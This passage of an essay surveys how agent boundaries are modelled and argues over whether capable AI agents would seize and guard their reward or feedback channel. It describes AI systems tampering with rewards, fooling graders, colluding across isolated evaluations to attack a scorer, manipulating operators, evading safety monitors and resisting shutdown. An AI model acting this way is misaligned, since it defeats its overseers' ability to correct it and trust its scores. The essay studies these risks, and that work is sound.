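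A fake observation has no value in itself under a goal like the second one, or under Mennen's. But the utility function doesn't have to appear anywhere in the agent. It belongs to whoever chooses $s_1$, and Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define the initial program exercise "genuine choice". The formula defines what makes a program good, but not how such a program would represent its goal or make decisions.

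It also leaves unclear which part of the world is the agent after the first step. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may quickly disappear. Orseau and Ring see it as a strength that their framework lets us ask what an agent is and what it means for one to die.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they think it makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence. This criticism seems right if the aim is to predict what an agent will do. We can see from AIXI's formula that it will explore when information is valuable enough. To work out when the best square of cells would explore, we would have to know the laws of its world in detail, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we "greatly lack insight" into the laws of our own.

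### Tables of possible worlds

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, keep a boundary but let us move it. A Cartesian frame consists of a set $A$ of choices for the agent, a set $E$ of possible environments, and a function that gives a world for each pair:

$$A \times E \to W$$

We can write a small frame as a table with a row for each choice and a column for each environment. Each cell contains a possible world, including everything that happens out of the agent's sight.

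Garrabrant's forum post *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain. The utilities in brackets are invented.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Dry in the rain (0.8) | Carrying a useless umbrella (0.6) |
| No umbrella | Soaked (0) | Unencumbered in the sun (1) |

The goal is a function of the world in the cell, so we can write it down without mentioning actions or observations. We can also divide the same four worlds between agent and environment in other ways:

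- If the agent can check the weather first, the table has two more rows, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny". The first of these leads to 0.8 or 1.
- If one agent controls both the umbrella and the weather, there are four rows and one column.
- If the agent is a powerless bystander, there is one row and four columns.
- If we swap the rows and columns, the weather becomes the agent and the person with the umbrella becomes its environment.

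The world where someone gets soaked has utility 0 in all these frames. Redrawing the boundary changes what the agent can do to achieve its goal, but not the goal itself.

We can also move a single choice across the boundary. Suppose one program steers a cleaning robot's wheels left or right and another moves its arm up or down. If we treat the whole robot as the agent, its table has four rows. If we treat only the wheel program as the agent, the table has two rows and twice as many columns, because the arm is now part of the environment.

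Cartesian frames can also represent a world without the agent. In one of Garrabrant's examples, a meteor strikes before the agent is born. He adds a column for the meteor with the same world in every row, because the agent's choice makes no difference. The designer can assign that world any utility, whereas AIXI can only value the observations that a program goes on producing.

Inputs and outputs become facts about the table. An agent controls a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another makes it false in every column. It observes a fact if, for any two rows, there is a row that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. An agent with any choices can't both control and observe the same fact. If it could observe, in this sense, whether it was carrying the umbrella, it would have the contradictory option "carry it if I'm not carrying it, and don't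 if I am".

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to move between detailed and coarse descriptions of a world. A goal about camera images is then a goal over one coarse description, in which a clean room is the same world as a dirty room hidden behind a photograph of a clean one.

The framework describes what an agent could do, but not what it will do. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities over the environments to future work, and without them a frame can't be used to describe an agent as maximising expected utility. The frame also takes the set of worlds as given, so a designer who wants to score worlds by the dust in them still has to recognise dust in each one.

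### Goals about which computations run

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, try to do without a boundary. The laws of physics don't single out any observer, so they don't specify which part of the universe is an agent's camera. A Cartesian hypothesis therefore needs *bridge rules*, which translate physical states into observations and actions into physical changes. Kosoy and Appel think these rules are likely to take more bits to describe than the laws of physics.

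Bridge rules also allow some absurd hypotheses to have short descriptions. A hypothesis about pixels needs little extra code to specify that physics will change if the whole camera image goes black, although, as Kosoy and Appel write, throwing a towel on the camera "should not break physics". If this exception adds 10 bits, the hypothesis keeps about a thousandth of the original's weight, and no evidence can count against it until the camera goes black. In a description of the fundamental physics, a black camera image is a very complicated event, so the same exception would be far less probable.

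#### Finding the agent in the universe

Their physicalist agent has no bridge rules. Each of its hypotheses is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. The agent applies a calculation called the *bridge transform* to this belief to work out which programs the universe runs. It knows its own source code, so it can locate itself by finding where the universe runs that code and on what inputs. Under a given hypothesis, the universe may contain one copy of the agent, several or none.

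Roughly, the universe runs a program if what happens physically depends on the program's output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by

$$\min(0.9,\, 0.2) + \min(0.1,\, 0.8) = 0.3$$

The lamp could behave this way even if it ignored the program 30% of the time, so the bridge transform puts the chance that the universe isn't running the program at no more than 0.3.

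This requires the agent to be uncertain about the output. If it were already sure that 2 + 2 is 4, every possible state of the universe would agree with that answer, and the universe would trivially count as computing it. To represent this uncertainty, Kosoy and Appel use sets of probability distributions, without saying how likely each one is, and have the agent judge its options by the worst case. They regard this as natural for an agent that is part of the universe and can't hold a complete description of it.

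#### What the goal refers to

The goal is a loss function, where lower is better. The loss depends on what programs output and which of those outputs the universe depends on. Defining it over physical states would expose the agent to ontological crises, and translating it between hypotheses would require a new kind of bridge rule, with the same problems as the old kind.

For a diamond maximiser, the designer would write a simulation of some theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. A history full of diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. The goal then keeps its meaning when the agent adopts a new theory of physics. Two agents with different cameras and limbs can also have the same goal, whereas a shared goal is hard to define when each agent's goal is about its own actions and observations.

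The designer still has to choose the theory that defines diamonds, and two definitions that match in our universe may differ in others. Kosoy and Appel also didn't know how to handle a theory of physics that includes chance events.

Physicalist agents can also be selfish, meaning that their loss depends only on the histories they experience. Kosoy and Appel prove that if a Cartesian boundary really exists, and the agent's computer doesn't simulate the agent, such a loss gives each policy the same value that an ordinary goal about histories would. A selfish robot that wants to see a clean room will therefore still want the photograph. A physicalist agent avoids this by having a loss that refers to computations outside itself.

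#### The monotonicity principle

The original theory also limits which goals are possible. Running more computations can never make things worse. In an example from the comments on the post, an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green one. If $L$ is the loss, then

$$L(\text{neither}) \;\ge\; L(\text{red only}) \;\ge\; L(\text{both})$$

and the same holds with green in place of red. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. It follows from the fact that the agent can never be sure that a computation isn't running, because a closer look at the universe might always reveal it. Suppose a designer sets the loss at 10 if the universe runs a simulation of torture and 0 if it doesn't. The agent judges by the worst case, so it assigns a loss of 10 either way and has no reason to prevent the torture.

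The destruction of everything is then the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world can't do harm, however bad that world is. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never bad. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down.

The obvious objection is that people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing. The reply Kosoy and Appel find most plausible is that humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make us so. They also suggest that the formalism may be wrong, or that what looks like a preference for death might be a belief in some kind of afterlife, since an agent can never be certain that death is the end. Finally, they say we might accept the strange consequences.

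They also argue that an AI with such a goal would rarely act very differently from what its user wanted. It would choose wrongly between destroying everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after something had already gone badly wrong. This is not very reassuring, because preventing outcomes worse than extinction is one of the things people might most want from a powerful AI. In a later review of the post, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

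*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) presents a revision, with mathematics by Kosoy, that removes the restriction. Its "conservative" bridge transform keeps only the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the hypothesis allows, along with what follows from them. The agent can then conclude that certain programs aren't running, so a loss function can penalise torture.

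The revision has its own drawback, because learning more about mathematics or physics can replace one confident conclusion with another. In the original theory, it could only narrow down the possibilities. Suppose there is one program with two possible outputs and only one possible physical state. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the universe isn't running the program. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the universe is running it.

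Ogren now considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap. Nobody has yet defined regret for physicalist agents or proved a bound on it, and the formal guarantees will need assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. The theory therefore explains how an agent without a boundary could have a goal about the world, but not how well it would learn to achieve it.

### Whether boundaries are real

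These models treat the boundary differently, which raises the question of whether there is a fact about where an agent ends. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the division between agent and environment as a way of "conceptually carving up the world". On this view, the boundary is part of how we describe the world rather than a fact about the world itself.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues defend a broader version of this view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They start from a common account of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that we can't tell whether a system meets any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

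They illustrate the ambiguity of the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, we might count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. We could likewise draw a learning program's boundary around the whole neural network or around its last few layers, and the optimal policy can change with the choice.

The other conditions also depend on choices we make. Whether a system counts as the source of its actions can depend on which variables we put in our causal model. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, unless we adopt some principle that excludes such goals. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if we require the rule itself to change.

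Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. They show that we have to choose a frame, but not that all frames are equally good. They suggest that we might choose a frame by how well it helps us predict or explain a system. If the best frame for predicting a robot always puts the boundary at its camera and motors, that is a fact about the robot, even though we chose to care about prediction.

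Others want the system to determine its own boundary. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simple simulated agents, suggests defining an agent as an open physical system that defines and maintains its own stable causal borders and whose actions originate within it. A living cell is a good candidate because it builds and repairs its own membrane, but a cleaning robot is not, because people build and repair its casing.

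Andrew Critch's *Boundaries* sequence (LessWrong, 2022) also treats boundaries as features of the world. He describes the boundary of a cell, a person or a country as an approximate causal separation between inside and outside. The system acts on the world through one part of the boundary, and the world affects the system through another. We can then ask how much influence crosses by other routes. A robot's camera and motors may form a good boundary most of the time, but an anvil that falls on its processor affects the robot without going through the camera. AIXI's model assumes that the world can affect the agent only through its input channel.

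The choice of boundary affects how we classify goals. If the robot's boundary is at its lens, the light that enters is its observation and the stored image is an internal state. If the boundary is around its processor, the camera is part of the environment and the image is the observation. In the terms of Cartesian world models, the same robot's goal about images can therefore be internal or observation-based. If we drew the boundary around the robot and the room together, even the dust under the sofa would be an internal state, but the robot's task of removing it would be the same.

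## The argument that the boundary makes agents dangerous

Wherever we draw the boundary, whatever an agent learns about its goal while it is running has to reach it through some physical channel. One worry is that a capable agent would take control of this channel and defend it against everyone, including its designers. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent works out what produces its inputs.
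2. Its goal is a function of those inputs.
3. It can control the inputs, and this scores at least as well as doing the intended task.

Controlling a signal is often more reliable than doing a difficult job, so an agent that plans for the long run would seize the channel and guard it. If the two options scored exactly the same, the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, develop this argument for an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations.

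### A number on a box

Michael Cohen explains their main example in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose the designers have a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. The designers have therefore measured exactly what they care about. Cohen dislikes calling input tampering "specification gaming" because the term suggests that a better specification would have prevented it.

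The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The *distal* model predicts that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* model predicts that it equals the number the camera sees. Both fit all the data as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

The agent can test the two models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, so it rejects the distal model. From then on, its best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera.

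The designers could hold up the paper themselves during training, before the agent does, and press a button to mark those rewards as invalid. But the proximal model would still fit the data with a small change, which is that the reward equals what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. This makes the model slightly more complex, and Cohen would like people to study whether changes of this kind could make it so complex that the agent never considers it.

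Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent can "never disambiguate the message from the referent". When people send a large reward because they are satisfied with the world, the agent may instead conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. The designers could rule out that hypothesis by giving the agent a prior that treats rewards as evidence about the world. But they would then have to specify what the rewards are evidence of, which they had hoped the agent would learn.

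### When the experiment is worthwhile

Cohen's argument depends on several assumptions about the agent. It has to form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. He thinks many valuable tasks require this, just as someone who plays a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what earns points in each one. The agent also has to plan rationally under uncertainty, and it must not start out considering the distal model far more probable than the proximal one. It must also lose little reward by testing which model is right.

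A simple calculation shows how these assumptions fit together. Suppose the agent has $N$ steps left and earns an average reward of $r$ per step by working honestly. It gives the proximal model a probability of $q$. Testing takes one step, earns nothing during that step, and settles the question. If the proximal model is right, the agent can earn 1 in every later step. Without the test it expects $rN$, and with the test it expects $(N-1)\,[\,q + (1-q)\,r\,]$. The test is worthwhile when

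$$(N-1)\;q\,(1-r) > r$$

If honest work earns 0.6 and the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, it should run the test whenever it has more than 151 steps left. If that probability is one in a billion, it needs about 1.5 billion steps left.

Chess is an example where $q$ is tiny. A chess-playing agent can predict its rewards using just the rules of the game. The rival hypothesis is that it is on a planet where a computer simulates the game and sends a reward when it registers a win. This hypothesis is vastly more complicated, and chess moves are a poor way to test it. But a robot that works among people, cameras and computers has to model all of these anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. The assumption therefore tends to fail for narrow systems and hold for the general-purpose ones that many companies want to build.

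### Guarding the camera

Holding up a piece of paper would work only until people noticed and switched the agent off. Cohen and Hutter's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, argues that the agent would never stop trying to raise the probability that its camera will see a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could all damage the camera, and using more energy can always reduce the risk slightly. The agent would therefore compete with people for all usable energy to fortify its camera.

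Reducing even a tiny risk can be worth a lot of trouble to an agent. Suppose it expects a reward of 1 in each of the next billion steps, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all. Cutting that chance to one in ten million adds 900 to its expected total, so it would give up its full reward for hundreds of steps to do it.

This part of the argument also assumes that the agent can gain that much power and that it can beat people in a direct contest. Neither assumption follows from the existence of a Cartesian boundary. An agent that wants to control its camera but can't overpower its owners may have no better option than to do its job.

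The owners might also use other AI systems to watch the agent. Cohen expects this to fail if the watchers have the same kind of goal. The most capable agent could offer to take over and give all of them maximum reward forever, and they would have no reason to refuse.

That reply assumes that the watchers also plan far ahead. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers a monitor whose only goal is a high reward on its current episode (the set of actions that share a reward). A promise of later reward would not sway this monitor, and hiding an attack would risk a low reward now. It would therefore probably report the attack, unless the attack was too subtle for the developers to recognise or the attacker could manipulate the monitor.

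### Whether training on reward creates a desire for reward

The second premise is true of AIXI by definition. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect it to be true of trained systems. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. His essay mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network directly so that it takes rewarded actions more often.

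In these methods, reward is a signal that changes the network. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment, the robot's network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up, but doesn't automatically make the robot want the button pressed.

The robot may later learn exactly what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, the update would make it more inclined to press buttons in future, so it would put away less rubbish. A robot that cared about putting away rubbish would therefore have a reason to leave the button alone.

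One objection is that training selects for whatever gets the most reward, and so should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but most people don't aim to do this. Selecting for reward also selects for seeking anything that always accompanies it. If the agent earns reward only by reaching a certain square, and that square is the only red object it sees, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward.

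Theorems show that some algorithms eventually learn the policy with the most reward. Turner thinks these theorems don't apply to real agents, because they require much more exploration than any real agent could survive.

#### Cohen's replies

Cohen responds to this argument in Hear This Idea. He suggests avoiding the word "reward." An agent that keeps meeting new tasks has to treat some of its observations as evidence about what it should be doing. These might be the score in a game or a user's praise for an assistant. The agent can interfere with these observations whatever we call them.

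He also finds it implausible that a system could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. He replies that evolution is slow and crude, and that future algorithms will be much quicker to discard policies that neglect reward. He accepts that a narrowly trained agent might be so sure its reward comes from the task that it never considers anything else. In that case he thinks "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" mean the same thing.

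His first reply shows that capable agents need feedback, but an agent can use feedback without valuing it for its own sake. A doctor uses a thermometer to check whether a drug is working, and doesn't try to cure the patient by putting the thermometer in cold water. An agent could likewise learn from its score and ignore any score it had forged. Whether training produces this attitude depends partly on whether forged scores earned reward during training, because the updates would then have strengthened forging.

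Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for his robot. These models are trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner noted in his essay that he hadn't yet analysed this case. He has since accepted the point and now thinks AI systems are more likely to pursue reward directly than he thought in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make them do so spontaneously.

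#### Three motives that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains why high reward in training doesn't tell us which goal an AI has. It describes three kinds of AI that could all earn the maximum:

| Kind of AI | Why it earns reward in training | What its goal is about |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | It wants the reward | The reward signal |
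| Schemer | It wants something later, such as many paperclips, and needs to keep its influence until then | The world beyond the interface |
| Kludge | Many narrow motives, each active in certain contexts, together produce rewarded behaviour | Often its own actions, such as closing every bracket in its code |

Which of these we get therefore depends on other features of training. A single general motive may have an advantage over many narrow ones because training can strengthen it in every task. *Physics of RL* formalises this for training on diverse environments. Many possible long-term goals would lead an AI to scheme, which favours schemers. But schemers have to work out why reward would help them achieve their goals, so pressure to think quickly may favour the other two. A system may also stay close to what it learned from imitating human text, since training never optimises its behaviour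 perfectly.

An AI with the motive that developers want may score below the maximum. If a faulty test rewards wrong answers, an AI that honestly follows instructions will score lower than all three.

Turner therefore seems right that training on reward doesn't establish the second premise. But an agent can have other reasons to take over the channel. His essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to prevent updates to its values that it wouldn't endorse. A schemer that wanted paperclips could guard the button as closely as an agent that wanted the reward.

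### Removing the gain

The third premise assumes that the agent has something to gain from controlling its channel. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) presents a design meant to remove this gain, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI is related to AIXI and runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards.

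BoMAI interacts with the operator in episodes of limited length and cares only about its reward in the current one. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends at once and the remaining steps earn 0. BoMAI can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then its rewards for the episode are fixed, so it gains nothing from power outside the room. It can still learn from every earlier episode, because the period it cares about needn't be the same as the period it learns from.

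The sealed room matters as well as the short episodes. Cohen points out in the interview that an agent concerned only with the next hour might try to break the clock that marks the end of the hour. In the sealed room, opening the door stops the rewards whatever the clock shows.

#### The memory cell

Even this setup doesn't fully remove the incentive. BoMAI might suspect that its reward is the number stored in a memory cell rather than the number the operator types. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit all the evidence, just as the distal and proximal models did.

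Cohen and colleagues deal with this by changing the prior. Each candidate program gets only a limited stretch of tape for predicting what happens during an episode. If the stretch has $\ell$ cells, the program's weight includes a factor of $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1/2$, a program that needs ten extra cells has its weight divided by 1,024. Between episodes, programs can use unlimited tape.

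A program can save space by treating the outside world as frozen during an episode and simulating its changes afterwards. A program in which BoMAI's actions change the outside world, and this affects BoMAI's reward within the same episode, has to track the room and the outside world at the same time. The prior therefore gives more weight to programs in which BoMAI can't increase its reward by influencing the outside world.

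Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only models of this harmless kind approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes.

The safety proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model of the harmful kind needs more memory than the true model. As partial evidence, the paper reports that memory use increased with environment size among the better agents on a public leaderboard. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and it covers only what happens eventually. For the period before then, the paper relies on an informal argument that BoMAI will quickly learn that its rewards stop when the door opens, long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans.

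#### What confinement costs

Confinement doesn't stop the agent from manipulating the operator. BoMAI has an incentive to convince the operator, whether or not its answers are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people could discover the deception and adjust the system without risking a catastrophe. They take blackmail more seriously, but think the operator could defeat most threats by doing nothing after leaving the room.

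The larger drawback is that BoMAI is less useful, because it can achieve things only through what the person in the room comes to understand. A robot can't clean a house from inside that room, and a software agent can't repair a company's servers from there. The design shows that the third premise can fail, but by giving up the long tasks and direct access to the world that make agents valuable.

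Other designs leave the agent free to act but change how it chooses. Cohen and Hutter have worked on a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst of its plausible models and asks a human mentor to take over when every option looks bad. It would rarely try the experiment with the paper, because some plausible model would predict disaster.

A *quantiliser* imitates a person performing better than usual, for instance by sampling from the best 10% of what she might do. But any good imitator is a little uncertain about what she would do. If it gives a one-in-a-million probability to some strange plan that no person would attempt, and the designers ask for the best one-in-a-trillion of its outputs, they may get that plan.

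### Evidence from current systems

AI systems now frequently get high scores in ways their developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers into their code, exploit the tests that check their work, and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. Some cite the instruction not to do this while ignoring it. The overview quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes include an explicit rationale, often one that presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

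A model may write the expected answers into its code simply because training strengthened that habit, without seeking reward for its own sake. Redwood Research counts such habits as reward hacking and reserves "reward-seeker" for an AI that chooses its actions because they lead to reward.

Controlled experiments have come closer to the second kind. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Anthropic researchers produced a model that cared about reward hacking when writing code but behaved well in chat. It therefore didn't have one goal across all situations.

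*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Its goal seemed to be a high reward on the current episode, but it behaved well in evaluations that had no clear grader. This is the best evidence here that training can produce something like what the second premise describes. However, the researchers chose the environments because they were exploitable, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training does this.

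#### Agents that studied their scorer

An incident in July 2026 fits the first premise closely. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and attacked another company's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an inquiry by two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, who worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and had access to more than a thousand transcripts.

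About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they wanted a general way to make the automated scorer pass them. The investigators judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

These agents formed hypotheses about what produced their scores and ran experiments to test them, much as Cohen's agent does with its piece of paper. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached an answer, and they put a great deal of work into getting around that check.

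Other behaviour fits the argument less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do that. The investigators also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers.

The agents' interest in the scorer doesn't show that their goals were about their observations. An agent that wanted the reward itself would study the scorer, but so would one that wanted to complete its assignment and thought a passing score counted as completing it. So would an agent with a learned habit of beating tests, or a schemer that needed a good score to keep its influence. Even an agent that writes "I need a higher reward" may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that these differences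 in motivation matter because AIs that behave almost identically in training may behave very differently once people rely on them.

Researchers could learn more about an AI's goals from tests in which different goals lead to different choices. Redwood Research suggests "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own training inside an isolated container. An AI that wants reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then not deploy it. An AI that wants to keep its influence should decline. The AI may not believe the offer, though, and developers who trained it to pass such tests might just teach it to distrust them.

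Redwood Research's later article *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current systems as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly centred on performing well in training and evaluations. This claim is weaker than the second premise, but the incoherence does not prove that the premise will remain false as training changes.

### Whether AIXI is a guide to real agents

Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward and writes that it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward function is something like a constant. He doesn't think this matters much for alignment, because he knows of no kind of real system that would approach AIXI's behaviour as reinforcement learning made it more intelligent.

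Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter defend the use of idealised agents. They think nobody can prove anything about "future AI" because the concept is informal, and that analysis without a definite algorithm would be hand-waving. They compare their work to minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is best. In their view, nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, without minimax. Wyeth and Hutter also had alignment in mind when they gave AIXI a general utility function.

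The comparison with minimax works best for systems designed to approximate the ideal. AlphaZero's designers, for example, built it to search ahead for good moves against an opponent. Turner has the stronger case here, because nobody built today's language models to approximate AIXI's formula, and their goals, if they have any, come from a training process that the formula doesn't describe.

But explicit models can expose problems that are easy to miss in an informal argument. The memory-cell problem appeared when Cohen and colleagues asked which programs would fit BoMAI's evidence, even though the sealed room looks safe when described in words. The same question applies to any system that learns where its rewards come from. AIXI theory is therefore useful for working out what an agent with a given goal would do, including a trained system that did come to want reward.

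It is much less useful for predicting which goal a trained system will have. AIXI has the same goal in every situation. The model that Anthropic trained on exploitable environments pursued reward when it could see a grader and behaved well when it couldn't, and AIXI's formula contains nothing that corresponds to that difference.
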